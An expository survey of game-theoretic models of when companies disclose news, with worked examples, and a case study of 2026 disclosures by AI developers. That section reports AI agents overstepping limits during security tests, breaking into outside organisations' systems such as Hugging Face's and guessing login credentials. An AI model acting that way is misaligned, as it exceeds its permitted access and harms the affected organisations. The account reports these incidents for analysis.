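Good reports still trigger no disclosures and bad ones still do, but the wave no longer grows steadily as the report gets worse. It is largest after a mediocre report. If a report of 0.4 is true, the manager has been withholding a value of 0.4 in the hope of something better and now does best to confirm it. If a report of 0.1 is true, the manager has nothing worth disclosing. The only managers who respond are those for whom the report is false and who can prove that their companies are worth more.

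Libgober and colleagues also let managers choose when to disclose, at a cost. If disclosing early costs more than disclosing late, nobody discloses early. If delay costs more, managers with the best news disclose before the report, and those with middling news disclose afterwards if the report is bad enough. Acharya and colleagues find the same division between early and late disclosers, but in Libgober and colleagues' model good news comes out early because of the cost of delay.

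The results change further if the truth of a report depends on whether the manager knows anything. *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024) considers information produced inside a company, such as the result of a clinical trial. A report may be real or fake if the manager has a result, but must be fake if the manager has none, because there is nothing to leak. The manager decides whether to disclose before seeing the report.

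In this setting, no single threshold can be an equilibrium. Suppose managers disclosed every value above some y. If a report just above y appeared about a silent company, investors would conclude that it was fake, since an informed manager would have disclosed such a value. They would then think the manager more likely to be uninformed, which would raise the company's price. Managers with values just above y would therefore prefer to stay silent and be taken for uninformed. Frenkel and colleagues show that the equilibrium has two thresholds. Managers withhold values below the lower one, disclose values above the upper one, and in between disclose with a probability that rises with the value.

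Here too, the expected report reduces disclosure. In the limiting case where reports about informed managers are always real, managers withhold all values below 0.5, compared with those below 1/3 if there were no report. This assumes that values are uniform between 0 and 1 and that managers are informed with probability 3/4. Their main model does not let managers speak again after the report, so it supports the claim that managers delay disclosure before public news but cannot be used to test whether a wave of disclosures follows.

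Frenkel and colleagues consider a manager who sees the report before making a single decision, and they confirm that the irrelevance result fails there too. The threshold rises as the report improves, until the report is so good that investors who hear nothing from the manager treat it as fake. Improving the report beyond that point doesn't change what the manager discloses.

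## How does one sender's disclosure change when others speak?

A company's disclosure can push other companies to disclose by convincing investors that the others probably have news too, or by changing what investors think that news is worth. Dye and Sridhar (1995), in *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*, set out to explain cases in which companies followed one another in disclosing. After Citibank announced how much of its Third World lending was in default, many other large banks did the same. Several insurers disclosed, one after another, what they might owe for hurricanes Hugo and Andrew.

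Dye and Sridhar assume that companies tend to learn their news at the same time. Acharya and colleagues say they assume the exact reverse. In their model, companies learn their news at independent times, but the contents are related, so a company's news is more likely to be bad if the public news is bad. The two assumptions lead to different predictions about which disclosures others will follow.

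### When companies learn at the same time

In Dye and Sridhar's model, as Acharya and colleagues summarise it, each of several companies may have received news and can disclose it in either of two periods. If one company is informed, the others probably are too, but their values are independent. The more companies disclose in the first period, the more disclose in the second, because investors grow more suspicious of those still silent.

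To illustrate the inference, suppose two companies, A and B, have values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With probability 0.5, the industry has just finished a common exercise, such as counting storm claims, and each company learns its value with probability 0.9. Otherwise, each learns its value with probability 0.1. To simplify the arithmetic, assume the companies care only about today's price.

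In the morning, investors think that B is informed with probability 0.5. The one-date formula gives a threshold of 0.41, so B stays silent if its news is worth 0.35. In the afternoon A discloses. Investors now know that A was informed, which raises the probability that the common exercise has taken place from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability that B is informed becomes

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The threshold falls to 0.30, and B discloses its 0.35 that afternoon. About 18 percent of silent companies in B's position would disclose at once. If the industry had a third company and both of the others had disclosed, the probability would be 0.89 and the threshold 0.25. Further disclosures would add little, since the probability can't go above 0.9.

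The calculation doesn't use the value that A disclosed, so B's threshold falls to 0.30 whether A's news was worth 0.5 or 0.95. Even excellent news from A lowers the price of B, which would be odd if the two companies' values were related.

A's silence has the opposite effect. If A could have disclosed in the afternoon but did not, investors think it less likely that B knows anything, and B's price rises from 0.41 to 0.44. A company that cared about later prices would therefore have a reason to wait, hoping the other company also stays silent.

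### When companies' news is related

When two companies have related news, a silent company hopes the other will disclose good news, just as it hopes for a good outside announcement in the previous section. Acharya and colleagues also considered the case where both companies choose when to speak. To company A, B's disclosure is like an outside announcement, except that its date depends on B's strategy, which in turn depends on A's. The researchers found the calculation too demanding and left the case unsolved, but they conjectured that disclosures would still cluster and that worse news would produce more clustering.

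Acharya and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Tse and Tucker, which found that earnings warnings cluster within industries but good news does not. This difference is better explained by companies' news being related in content than by its arriving at the same time. The evidence is not decisive, because a slump that gave many companies bad news in the same month would also produce a cluster of warnings, even if none of them timed its disclosure strategically.

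Back, Carlin and Kazempour (2021) solved the two-company case in *The Asset Pricing Implications of Plausible Deniability*. Each company learns its value at a random date before a known final date. The dates on which they learn are independent, but their values are correlated. Until a company discloses, it trades at the same price as any other silent company, and it wants its price to be high throughout.

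As with an outside announcement, the chance of good news keeps a company's disclosure threshold above its price while it stays silent. Here the good news would have to come from the other company, which has the same reason to wait.

An example from Back and colleagues is easier to follow with a final date one year away. The two companies' values have an average of 100 (after an adjustment for risk), a standard deviation of 15 and a correlation of 0.5. If neither company has disclosed by day 73, the disclosure threshold is 99.0, and their formula gives a price of about 98.0 for a silent company. With only one company, the threshold and the price would both be 98.7. The price is lower with two companies because the other company's silence is also bad news, while the threshold is higher because of the option to wait.

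The option is worth little. In the cases that Back and colleagues plot, the threshold is at most about 2 percent above the price. As with outside news, the gap disappears when the two values are unrelated or identical and is widest in between.

The gap is small partly because only fresh news can help the other company. A disclosure has to be above about 100.3 to raise the other company's threshold. A company holding old news discloses it when the threshold falls to the news's value, so old news disclosed on day 73 is always worth 99.0. Only a company that has just learned its value can disclose one above 100.3.

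The next table applies their formulas to three possible disclosures on day 73. The last column gives the date when the other company discloses if it is worth 95 and has learned this by then.

| Value the first company discloses on day 73 | Other company's threshold just afterwards | Date on which a company worth 95 discloses |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 98.3 | day 212 |
| 109 | 103.4 | day 308 |
| 119 | 108.6 | day 344 |

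The worse the news in the first disclosure, the sooner the second one follows. This is the clustering that Acharya and colleagues had conjectured. In the simultaneous-arrival example, the first company's value made no difference.

The two companies may disclose on the same day. After a disclosure of 99, the threshold drops from 99.0 to 98.3, and a company with news between those values discloses immediately. It has no further reason to wait, because no other company is left to disclose good news. The first disclosure has not hurt it, since its price while silent rises slightly, from 98.0 to 98.3. Back and colleagues call same-day disclosure an extreme case of clustering. It is also rare. In the example, the chance that the other company responds at once is under half a percent.

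### Did the silent company learn before or after?

In the baseline model, the threshold only fell, so investors did not need to know when a silent sender might have learned its news. With two companies, that date matters because a good disclosure raises the threshold.

Suppose the first company discloses 109 on day 73. By day 146, the other company's threshold has fallen from 103.4 to 101.9. If that company is still silent, investors have to consider three possibilities.

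| Situation of the silent company on day 146 | Probability | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| It has not learned its value | 80% | 104.5 |
| It learned before day 73 and is worth less than 99 | 9% | 90.4 |
| It learned after day 73 and is worth less than 101.9 | 11% | 92.4 |

A company that learned early and was worth 100 would have disclosed by day 73, when the threshold was 99.0. One that learned the same value on day 100 would have stayed silent, because the threshold was higher by then. Investors therefore apply a different cut-off to each group. The silent company's price is the weighted average of the three groups, 101.9.

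Investors have to separate the groups until day 239, when the threshold is back at 99.0. After that, every informed company that is still silent has news below the current threshold, no matter when it learned it. After a bad first disclosure, investors never need to separate the groups. Back and colleagues consider only two companies because each further company could add another cut-off. They leave open whether their method would work for more.

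Concealment costs shareholders money when investors are risk-averse and companies' values are related. One company's silence then suggests that the whole economy may be doing badly. Risk-averse investors dislike losses most in bad times, so they mark the shares down by more than the expected loss. In the example, average prices are up to about 1 percent lower than they would be if companies had to disclose at once. The earlier models assumed that investors were indifferent to risk, and in those models concealment did not change the average price.

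### AI developers' disclosures in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI agents had entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. In the first case, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reported on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July.

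The later cases mostly came from tests set up by Irregular, a contractor that evaluates models for several developers. OpenAI also disclosed a case from tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which its agents acted outside the permitted bounds.

| Developer and setting | When the incident happened | When the developer says it learned | When it disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
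| Anthropic, Irregular's tests | April onwards | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | May, by press accounts | 29 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI, AISI's tests | late July | 3 August | 4 August |
| Meta, Irregular's tests | May, by press accounts | no exact date; told by Irregular | about 5 August |
| Google, Irregular's tests | May | July | 18 September |

The May date for OpenAI and Meta comes from *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), which gives that date for all four developers. But Anthropic dates its earliest incident to April. According to Constantin, Irregular has confirmed that the four companies' cases in its tests were all the same issue and that it informed the developers in late July.

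According to these dates, the disclosures were much closer together than the incidents were. Strategic waiting could explain this if the developers had known about the incidents since the spring and had each waited for someone else to disclose first, but most of them say they did not know.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) has the most detailed chronology. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own past tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it told Irregular and the affected organisations. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI about a case from the same test environment, as OpenAI (2026) reported the following week. Meta also heard of its case from Irregular, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*.

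If this chronology is right, the disclosures clustered because the developers learned about the incidents within days of one another. This is closer to Dye and Sridhar's assumption about how news arrives than to Acharya and colleagues'. But in all three models, when a company learns its news does not depend on what others disclose. Here, one disclosure led Anthropic to search its logs for incidents it didn't know about. The result of that search reached OpenAI and Meta through a shared contractor, which is how they learned of their cases in Irregular's tests. OpenAI learned of its AISI case separately. AISI detected it on 28 July through its own monitoring and told OpenAI on 3 August.

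The delays after learning were also short. Anthropic published the incidents six days after finding them, and OpenAI took six days to disclose the Irregular case and one day to disclose each of the others. A company needs about that long to check the facts and warn the people affected, so little of the delay can have been strategic. Some of the affected organisations already knew by then and could have gone public themselves, as Hugging Face had done, which also made silence less attractive.

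The decision to publish may still have been partly strategic. A developer with a fairly mild incident looks better just after a rival has disclosed a serious one. In its post, Anthropic compares its incidents with OpenAI's and argues that its own were closer to operational failures than to model failures. The comparison fits the idea that bad news from one sender makes others more willing to speak. But it doesn't show that Anthropic would have kept quiet about its incidents without OpenAI's disclosure, since by its own account it would not have looked for them.

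The theories differ mainly on whether good news clusters too, and this sequence cannot test that because every disclosure in it was bad news. The sample is also small. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein cautioned that two in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. The later cases share one cause, so they add less evidence than independent cases would.

### Google's seven weeks

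Google is the most likely example of strategic waiting. It says it detected the incidents in July, but it confirmed them only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Press exposure prompted the disclosure, but it doesn't explain why Google had said nothing in the previous seven weeks.

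According to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*, Google said the incidents did not require public disclosure because the model's safety mechanisms eventually stopped it. Google's behavior is consistent with considering the incidents too minor to publish, but also with hoping nobody would ask.

Dye and Sridhar's reasoning suggests that staying silent should have become harder in August. Three developers had by then disclosed cases from the same contractor's tests, so outsiders had good reason to suspect its other clients, and journalists did. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked the contractor on 7 August or shortly before whether the known companies were the only ones with the problem. The contractor declined to go into details.

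But outsiders will suspect a silent company only if they know it may be affected. A reader who did not know which developers used Irregular had no special reason to suspect Google. The contractor may also have unintentionally reduced the suspicion. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) dates to 14 August, Irregular said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet commented. Anyone who took the phrase literally would have concluded that no other customer had anything to disclose, which would have made a silent developer look better.

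So the public record is equally consistent with strategic waiting by Google and with an ordinary judgement about what is worth publishing. The date of the press report cannot settle which explanation is right, because it does not show whether Google would have spoken later without the report. Internal records of who knew what, and of why Google decided against an announcement, could help distinguish the two.

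The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the other developers' arrival dates, because the senders report these dates themselves and outsiders cannot observe them. "Learned" can also mean several things. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points out that OpenAI missed warning signs of suspicious agent behaviour, so the company had evidence before 20 July, even if nobody had drawn the conclusion. Anthropic's test records had likewise contained its incidents since April. The models treat a sender that does not look at its own records as uninformed, although it could have been informed at any time.

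The sequence also includes only developers that spoke. Others may have searched their records and found nothing, found something and kept quiet, or never searched. As The Blaze notes, Irregular's report gives no total number of incidents, so outsiders can't work out what share of developers with something to disclose have disclosed it.

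## Is a late disclosure read as better or worse than an early one?

In a 2014 model by Guttman and colleagues, investors read a late disclosure at least as favourably as an early one when the manager may still be hiding something else. In earlier models, each sender had only one piece of news, so disclosing it left nothing to hide, and the date didn't matter for news of a given value. A manager with two pieces of news can disclose one and withhold the other, so the date of the disclosure affects what investors believe about the other piece.

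### Two results, two dates

Suppose a company's value depends on a domestic result and a foreign result, and nobody knows either at the start. On the first date, the manager learns each result with probability p, independently of the other and of how good it is. On the second date, the manager again has probability p of learning any result still unknown. If p is 0.5, the manager knows a given result by the end of the second date with probability 0.75.

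On each date the manager may disclose any of the results they know, or none. Investors can tell which market a disclosed result comes from, but they never see when the manager learned it. The manager wants a high average share price over the two dates. The two results have the same distribution and affect the company's value in the same way.

If both results come out, the final price is the same whatever the dates. If only one does, investors have to estimate the other. In Theorem 1, Guttman and colleagues compare two companies that have disclosed the same domestic result and nothing else by the end of the second date. The company that disclosed it on the second date has a price at least as high as the one that disclosed it on the first. This holds in every symmetric equilibrium in which a better disclosed result brings a higher price, provided both companies' histories can occur in that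 equilibrium.

The domestic result is worth the same whatever its age. The date of disclosure affects the price only through what it implies about a manager who says nothing about the foreign result. "When to disclose" acknowledges that one might instead expect investors to reward early disclosure, because a manager who discloses at once seems less likely to be hiding something.

### Who could still be hiding the foreign result?

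The manager may never have learned the foreign result, may have learned it on the second date and found it too poor to disclose, or may have known it since the first date. The date of the domestic disclosure matters mostly in the last case.

If the domestic result came out on the first date, such a manager has had two chances to disclose the foreign result as well. Investors can only conclude that the foreign result is worth less than they currently assume, because otherwise the manager would have disclosed it.

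Now suppose the domestic result came out on the second date because the manager had only just learned it. If the manager already knew the foreign result on the first date, it was the only result they knew, and they chose not to disclose it. The foreign result must then have been below the first-date threshold for disclosing a single result. That threshold can be well below what investors expect now, because on the first date they had not seen the good domestic result.

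The next table gives a numerical example. Given the domestic result, the foreign result is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and p is 0.5. The example assumes a first-date threshold of 0.1 on the same scale. Each column starts with 100 companies whose managers learn the domestic result on the date shown and disclose it at once. Companies missing from a column have disclosed their foreign result.

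| What the manager knows about the foreign result | Domestic result out on the first date | Domestic result out on the second date |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned it | 25 companies, average 0.50 | 25 companies, average 0.50 |
| Learned it on the second date and withholds it | 8 companies, average 0.17 | 9 companies, average 0.18 |
| Learned it on the first date and withholds it | 17 companies, average 0.17 | 5 companies, average 0.05 |
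| Investors' estimate of the foreign result | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Managers who have hidden the foreign result since the first date have an average foreign result of 0.05 if the domestic disclosure was late and 0.17 if it was early. That difference alone would lower the estimate after a late disclosure, but there are also fewer of these managers, 5 instead of 17. The other 12 have foreign results between 0.1 and 0.33 and would have disclosed them on the first date. Those results are below the average for all companies that are silent about their foreign result, so removing these 12 raises the average.

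The increase does not depend on the numbers chosen. Investors already rule out every foreign result above their estimate, since a manager who knew one would disclose it. Any other results they can rule out after a late disclosure must therefore lie below the estimate, so excluding them raises it. Guttman and colleagues prove this step by extending the minimum principle to cases where investors can exclude some of the managers who might be hiding something.

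The gain from a late disclosure depends on how low the first-date threshold was. If managers would have disclosed any foreign result on the first date, a late domestic disclosure shows that the manager knew nothing then, and the estimate rises to 0.41, as if the manager had only one chance to learn the foreign result. If the first-date threshold was 0.33 or more, there is no gain.

There is also no gain if the two results are unrelated and the company's value is their sum. The manager can treat each result as a separate one-result game, with a threshold of 0.41 on the first date and 0.33 on the second, and neither disclosure affects the price of the other result. The theorem still holds, but only because the two prices are equal.

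### What if the manager waited on purpose?

The table assumes that late disclosers had only just learned the domestic result, but some might have known both results from the start and waited. Guttman and colleagues address this possibility with a proof by contradiction, which starts by supposing that the theorem is false and early disclosure brings the higher final price.

Disclosing the domestic result late does not lead to a lower final price than disclosing it early. A manager who knows only the domestic result has a reason to wait, because a better foreign result may turn up that the manager would rather show alone. Some of these managers still disclose on the first date. A manager who already knows that the foreign result is poor has no such reason to wait, so if waiting also lowered the final price, this manager would certainly disclose the domestic result at once. Nobody who knew both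 results on the first date would then wait and disclose only the domestic one. The only late disclosers would be the ones in the table, but their final price is at least as high as that of the early disclosers, which contradicts the assumption that waiting lowers it.

### When there is a threshold

With one piece of news, silence is worth the same to every sender, so a threshold rule follows almost automatically. But when there are two results and two dates, silence is worth more to a manager with a better result, because the manager can still disclose it later. A threshold rule is then an equilibrium only if a better result raises the benefit of disclosing now by more than it raises the benefit of waiting.

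Guttman and colleagues show that such an equilibrium exists when the company's value is normally distributed, each result equals that value plus independent noise of the same size, and p is below 0.95. On the first date, a manager who knows one result discloses it if it reaches the threshold. A manager who knows both discloses at least the better one if that reaches the threshold. The limit on p keeps investors' estimate from reacting too strongly when the threshold moves. Guttman and colleagues believe the equilibrium also exists for higher p but do not prove it, and they do not rule out equilibria without a threshold.

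In this equilibrium, the price is strictly higher after a late disclosure than after an early one if the disclosed result is good enough. If p is 0.5 and the disclosed result is extremely good, investors' estimate of the other result is about 0.27 standard deviations higher after a late disclosure. The standard deviation measures how uncertain investors remain about the other result once they have seen the disclosed one.

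In this equilibrium, any result above the threshold that is disclosed on the second date is new, because a manager who already knew it would have disclosed it on the first. So the higher price is not a reward for delay. A manager who learned a good result early could hold it back to imitate those who learned late, but would have to accept the low price that follows silence on the first date.

That loss must outweigh both the chance to show only a better foreign result later and the higher price that a late domestic disclosure receives. Any single result disclosed on the first date must therefore raise the price by at least a fixed amount. In the baseline model, by contrast, the sender disclosed old news without moving the price.

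Because of the jump, Guttman and colleagues' equilibrium holds only if investors are especially suspicious of a manager who discloses a single result just below the threshold. If investors reacted normally, some managers would gain by disclosing such a result. Nobody does so in equilibrium, so investors can't learn from experience whether their suspicion is justified. This assumption seems the least natural part of the construction, though Theorem 1 doesn't rely on this particular equilibrium.

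Managers who care more about the early price set a lower disclosure threshold on the first date. Guttman and colleagues give as examples managers who are about to issue shares or debt, expect a takeover, or plan to leave soon. If only the first price matters, the threshold is the same as in a game with two results and one date. Caring about the early price also lowered the threshold when managers were waiting for outside news, rather than for news of their own as they are here.

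### Where the result stops applying

A manager who has disclosed everything gets the same price whether the disclosure was early or late, so the result requires at least two pieces of news, one of them still undisclosed. Managers must also be able to show one without revealing the other.

Symmetry matters because investors infer from a lone domestic disclosure that the manager has no better foreign result to show. That inference may fail if one result affects the company's value much more than the other or usually arrives earlier. For example, Theorem 1 does not cover the case where everyone knows that managers always learn the domestic result on the first date, because a late domestic disclosure would then prove that the manager had deliberately delayed it.

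The underlying value must also stay fixed, and the date the manager learns a result must be unrelated to how good the result is. If failing projects take longer to produce results, a late result is bad news even from a manager who discloses at once.

Early disclosure can look better when it exposes the sender to more scrutiny. Kolb and Zhou describe a 2018 model by Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin in which the sender privately knows whether the state is good or bad and chooses when to let the public start learning about it. Starting early shows confidence because it gives the public more time to learn the truth before a deadline. In Guttman and colleagues' model, by contrast, disclosing early gives investors no extra chance to check anything.

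The closest real cases are companies that report only some of their results. Guttman and colleagues give the examples of drug makers with several trials and companies with several patent applications. The American patent office notifies a company when a patent is close to approval, and the company has wide discretion over when to announce this. Guttman and colleagues cite a 2006 working paper by Lansford, which found that companies time these announcements strategically. This finding supports the assumption that companies choose their dates, but it doesn't test the theorem. A test would have to compare equally good partial results announced on different dates, and separate the effect of investors' beliefs about the undisclosed results from the effect of other events between those dates.

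### When the evidence has no dates at all

Investors in Guttman and colleagues' model at least see when each disclosure happens. In *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations*, Antić and Pei (2026) consider evidence that passes from one sender to the next with no record of when anyone obtained it. They find that receivers may become more suspicious when a sender shows them more good news.

One of their examples is parents who tell their children stories about whether hard work pays. The truth never changes. Each generation observes one new story and, with probability δ, also receives the stories its parents chose to pass on. Otherwise the chain starts again. Parents want their children to work hard whatever the truth is, so they pass on the stories that make hard work look most worthwhile. They can leave stories out but cannot invent them. The children see how many stories of each kind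 they have received, but not the order in which the stories happened or when the chain last restarted.

As δ approaches 1, parents pass on only the most favourable kind of story and leave out even moderately good ones. In Dye's model, a sender who is more likely to have evidence discloses more. Here, parents probably have more stories when transmission is more reliable, yet they disclose a smaller range of them.

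Antić and Pei explain the difference by the bad stories that may have been left out between the good ones. Every generation observes exactly one story, so any number of bad ones may have been omitted between two good ones. With each additional good story, the child also learns of one more gap. When transmission is more reliable, the chain since the last break is likely to be longer and each gap is likely to contain more bad stories.

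Suppose stories are excellent, good or bad. If hard work is rewarded, 30 percent are excellent, 30 percent good and 40 percent bad. If it isn't, 10 percent are excellent, 20 percent good and 70 percent bad. Suppose also that parents share all the excellent and good stories. The table uses Antić and Pei's formula to show how one more good story changes the odds that hard work is rewarded.

| Chance that transmission succeeds | Effect of the good story itself | Effect of the extra gap | Combined effect on the odds |
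|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.5 | × 0.81 | × 1.22 |
| 0.9 | × 1.5 | × 0.58 | × 0.87 |

At 0.9, a good story makes the child more pessimistic, so parents leave it out. The switch happens at about 0.77. Above that value, parents who follow the same rule every generation pass on either only excellent stories or none at all.

Antić and Pei find that children still learn steadily more as transmission improves (as δ rises), comparing the most informative equilibria in which parents follow such a fixed rule. At the switching point, a good story doesn't change the odds, so children lose nothing when parents stop telling it.

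The main result depends on ruling out some odd equilibria. In these, parents might pass on good stories but hide excellent ones, because a child who heard an excellent story would assume that the parents were hiding many bad ones. Antić and Pei exclude such equilibria by requiring either that replacing a story with a better one makes the child more optimistic, or that parents who tell a story also tell all the better ones they know. They also assume that parents care only about what their own children do. Parents who also cared about their grandchildren would have to consider which stories their children would pass on, and Antić and Pei do not solve that problem.

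This result depends little on strategic delay. Antić and Pei show that the result still holds in a one-date game where a single sender has an unknown number of stories, at least if the sender tells every story above some cut-off. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) considers a similar problem, in which investors do not know how long a trader has been keeping a record, so a trader with many low returns can pretend to have a shorter one. The trader does not choose when to disclose either, whereas Guttman and colleagues' result comes from the manager's choice between disclosing now and waiting.

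Dates on the stories would help the children even though the truth never changes. Each generation observes exactly one story, so a child who saw the dates of two stories from the same unbroken chain could count how many were missing between them.

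## What happens when the facts change during the silence?

When the facts can change, news becomes less informative as it ages. A sender with good news therefore wants it to look recent, while a sender with bad news may want to prove that it is old. Senders have neither motive in the baseline model, where the value is fixed. Changing facts also give senders a reason to reveal news that lowers the receiver's estimate, which they never do in the baseline model.

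### Why reveal news that lowers the price?

Managers sometimes reveal such news because doing so makes later silence look less suspicious. In Kremer and colleagues' model, a company's value starts at a known level and changes each period by a random amount that averages zero. In each period the manager has the same chance of learning the current value. A manager who learns it can disclose it only in that period, and wants high share prices across all periods.

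Kremer and colleagues illustrate the model with a company whose value starts at 100. There are two periods, each change in value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and the manager learns the value with probability 0.9. If the manager cares equally about both prices, investors price first-period silence at 91.0, but the manager discloses any value above 90.4, so a manager whose company is worth 90.4 gives up 0.6 in the first period by disclosing.

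The manager recovers the 0.6 in the second period. Investors price second-period silence at 81.4 if the manager disclosed 90.4 in the first period, and at 78.8 if the manager stayed silent. The higher price helps if the manager is silent in the second period, either because the company's value has fallen or because there is nothing to disclose. The expected second-period price is therefore 90.4 after first-period disclosure and 89.8 after first-period silence, a difference of 0.6.

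Investors price the company lower after a second silence than after a first because they are less certain about its value. They have to allow for two random changes in that value, instead of the one they would allow for if the manager had just disclosed, so the worst values the manager could be hiding are lower. Nobody in the model dislikes risk, so uncertainty lowers the price only because investors assume that a silent manager may be hiding a low value.

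The gap between the threshold and the price widens when the manager cares more about the later price. If only the final price counts, the manager discloses values down to about 87.5, while the price after silence is 91.6. Short-sighted managers therefore disclose less in this model, whereas in the models where managers wait for outside news or a second result of their own, caring about the early price makes them disclose more.

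The minimum principle also fails in the first period. The threshold from the one-date game would result in the lowest possible price for silence, just under 91.0, but managers disclose some values below that threshold. Kremer and colleagues replace the principle with a weaker one that covers all the periods together. If a manager secretly switches to another disclosure rule, the prices this manager receives while silent add up, on average, to no more than they would if investors knew about the switch.

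The result depends on the "now or never" rule. Kremer and colleagues defend the rule on the grounds that American securities law requires companies to disclose current material information promptly, so late disclosure would prove that the manager had broken the law. They also acknowledge that if the manager could disclose old values later, then in the first of two periods he may hold back any value below the price investors set when he is silent. If the manager can prove only the latest change in value, not its level, each decision is the same as in the one-date game.

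*Voluntary Disclosure with Evolving News* (Aghamolla and An, 2019) reaches a similar result for a manager who everyone knows is informed. Disclosure costs money in this model, which prevents unraveling. The manager learns the company's profitability in each of two periods, and part of the first period's profitability carries over to the second. A manager exactly at the first-period threshold discloses even though silence would bring a higher price in that period.

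Again, disclosure helps the manager stay silent later, because investors count the lasting part of the disclosed value in full when they price the company if the manager is silent in the second period. If the manager stays silent in the first period, investors instead use the average value of all silent companies, which is lower than the value of the company at the disclosure threshold. As in Acharya and colleagues' model, the manager also has a reason to wait, because the company pays a dividend between the two periods, and a lucky dividend could make a silent manager's company look better than it is. Aghamolla and An find that the gain from disclosing outweighs this benefit of waiting.

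One prediction is that a manager who discloses in one period is less likely to disclose in the next. Suppose disclosure costs half a standard deviation of the new change in profitability. A manager who disclosed in the first period then discloses again with probability 0.87, staying silent only if profitability is more than 1.13 standard deviations below what investors expected. That probability is the same whether the news in the first disclosure was excellent or mediocre.

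Aghamolla and An cite several studies, going back to 1994, which found that companies often volunteer news that lowers their share price. Both models can explain this, but companies may also disclose bad news because they fear being sued for hiding it. The pattern alone is therefore weak support for either model.

### Evidence with a date

Kolb and Zhou drop the "now or never" rule and let the sender wait. The state of the facts is either good or bad and switches at random. At some random date, the sender obtains one piece of evidence showing the state on that date, and learns nothing further. The receiver estimates the probability that the state is currently good, and the sender wants that estimate to be high at every moment.

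The answer depends on whether the evidence has a timestamp. Medical test results and audit reports usually do. An old photograph that a newspaper reuses for a current story does not, and neither does the sales record of a deal that was ready to close but that the sales team held until the next quarter. If the state never changed, timestamps would make no difference in this model, because the sender would disclose good evidence at once and never disclose bad evidence.

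With timestamps, the sender still discloses good evidence immediately. The receiver can see how old the evidence is, so once it is disclosed, the receiver's estimate on any given day doesn't depend on when the sender disclosed it. Waiting would only lower the estimate until disclosure.

Bad evidence becomes less damaging as it ages, because the state may have improved since. Suppose each state lasts a month on average, so both switching rates are 1 per month. When a sender discloses bad evidence that is *a* months old, the receiver's estimate is ½(1 − exp(−2*a*)). The table uses 30-day months.

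| Age of the bad evidence | Estimate just after disclosure |
|---|---|
| new | 0 |
| 10 days | 0.24 |
| 20 days | 0.37 |
| 35 days | 0.45 |
| 60 days | 0.49 |

The sender waits until this estimate has risen to the value of silence. To find that date, suppose also that evidence takes two months to arrive on average (mu = 0.5 per month) and that the receiver starts with an estimate of ½. Write y = exp(−a/2) for the chance that no evidence has arrived after a months. There are two kinds of silent sender at that point:

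- A share y of all senders have no evidence, and the chance that their state is good is ½.
- A share ½(1 − y) hold bad evidence. Senders who hold it and whose state has since turned good make up ¼(1 − y) − (y − y⁴)/12 of all senders.

Since exp(−2a) is y⁴, disclosure and silence are worth the same when

½(1 − y⁴) = [½y + ¼(1 − y) − (y − y⁴)/12] / [y + ½(1 − y)].

This is Kolb and Zhou's condition for the delay, applied to evidence that arrives on the first day. Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

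1 = 4y³ + 3y⁴.

The solution is y = 0.56, so a is about 1.16 months, or 35 days, and silence is then worth 0.45.

The result is easy to check with 100 senders who start together. After 35 days, 56 have no evidence, 22 have disclosed good evidence and 22 hold bad evidence. The chance that the state is good is 0.5 for senders with no evidence and averages 0.325 for those with bad evidence. Across all 78 silent senders it averages 0.45, the same as for a sender whose bad evidence is 35 days old.

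The value of silence falls from 0.50 to 0.45 over the first 35 days and then stays there. Senders who receive bad evidence later also disclose it exactly 35 days after it arrives, so disclosures are spread out just as the arrivals were.

Waiting longer than that would be a mistake. Once the sender has shown the evidence, the receiver's estimate keeps rising towards 0.5. If the sender stays silent, the estimate remains at 0.45, because at any point the sender may have received bad evidence in the past month. Showing the evidence ends that suspicion, since the sender obtains evidence only once.

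The delay depends at first on the receiver's starting estimate. If that estimate is 0.9, a sender who gets bad evidence on the first day holds it for 43 days. If it is 0.1, the sender holds the evidence for only 18 days, because silence leaves the receiver's estimate so low that disclosing old bad evidence soon produces one just as high. In both cases, the delay for evidence that arrives later approaches 35 days. The sender's patience does not affect the delay, because the sender never has to accept a lower estimate now for a higher one later.

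Kolb and Zhou prove that this is the only equilibrium when evidence carries timestamps, and that the minimum principle holds at every date. If the bad state is permanent, bad evidence never becomes less damaging, and the sender never discloses it.

The evidence in Kremer and colleagues' model effectively has timestamps too, but their managers disclose news that lowers the price, whereas Kolb and Zhou's senders never do. The obvious reason is that Kolb and Zhou's senders can wait until disclosure no longer hurts them.

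### Good evidence without a date

Without timestamps, a sender can pass off old good evidence as new. Kolb and Zhou study this when the bad state is permanent, such as a lasting collapse in demand for a product. Senders then never disclose bad evidence, and the only question is when they disclose good evidence.

In the paper's main example, the good state ends at a rate λ of 0.5 per month, so it lasts two months on average. Evidence takes half a month to arrive on average. The sender discounts the future at a rate r, which is also 0.5 per month.

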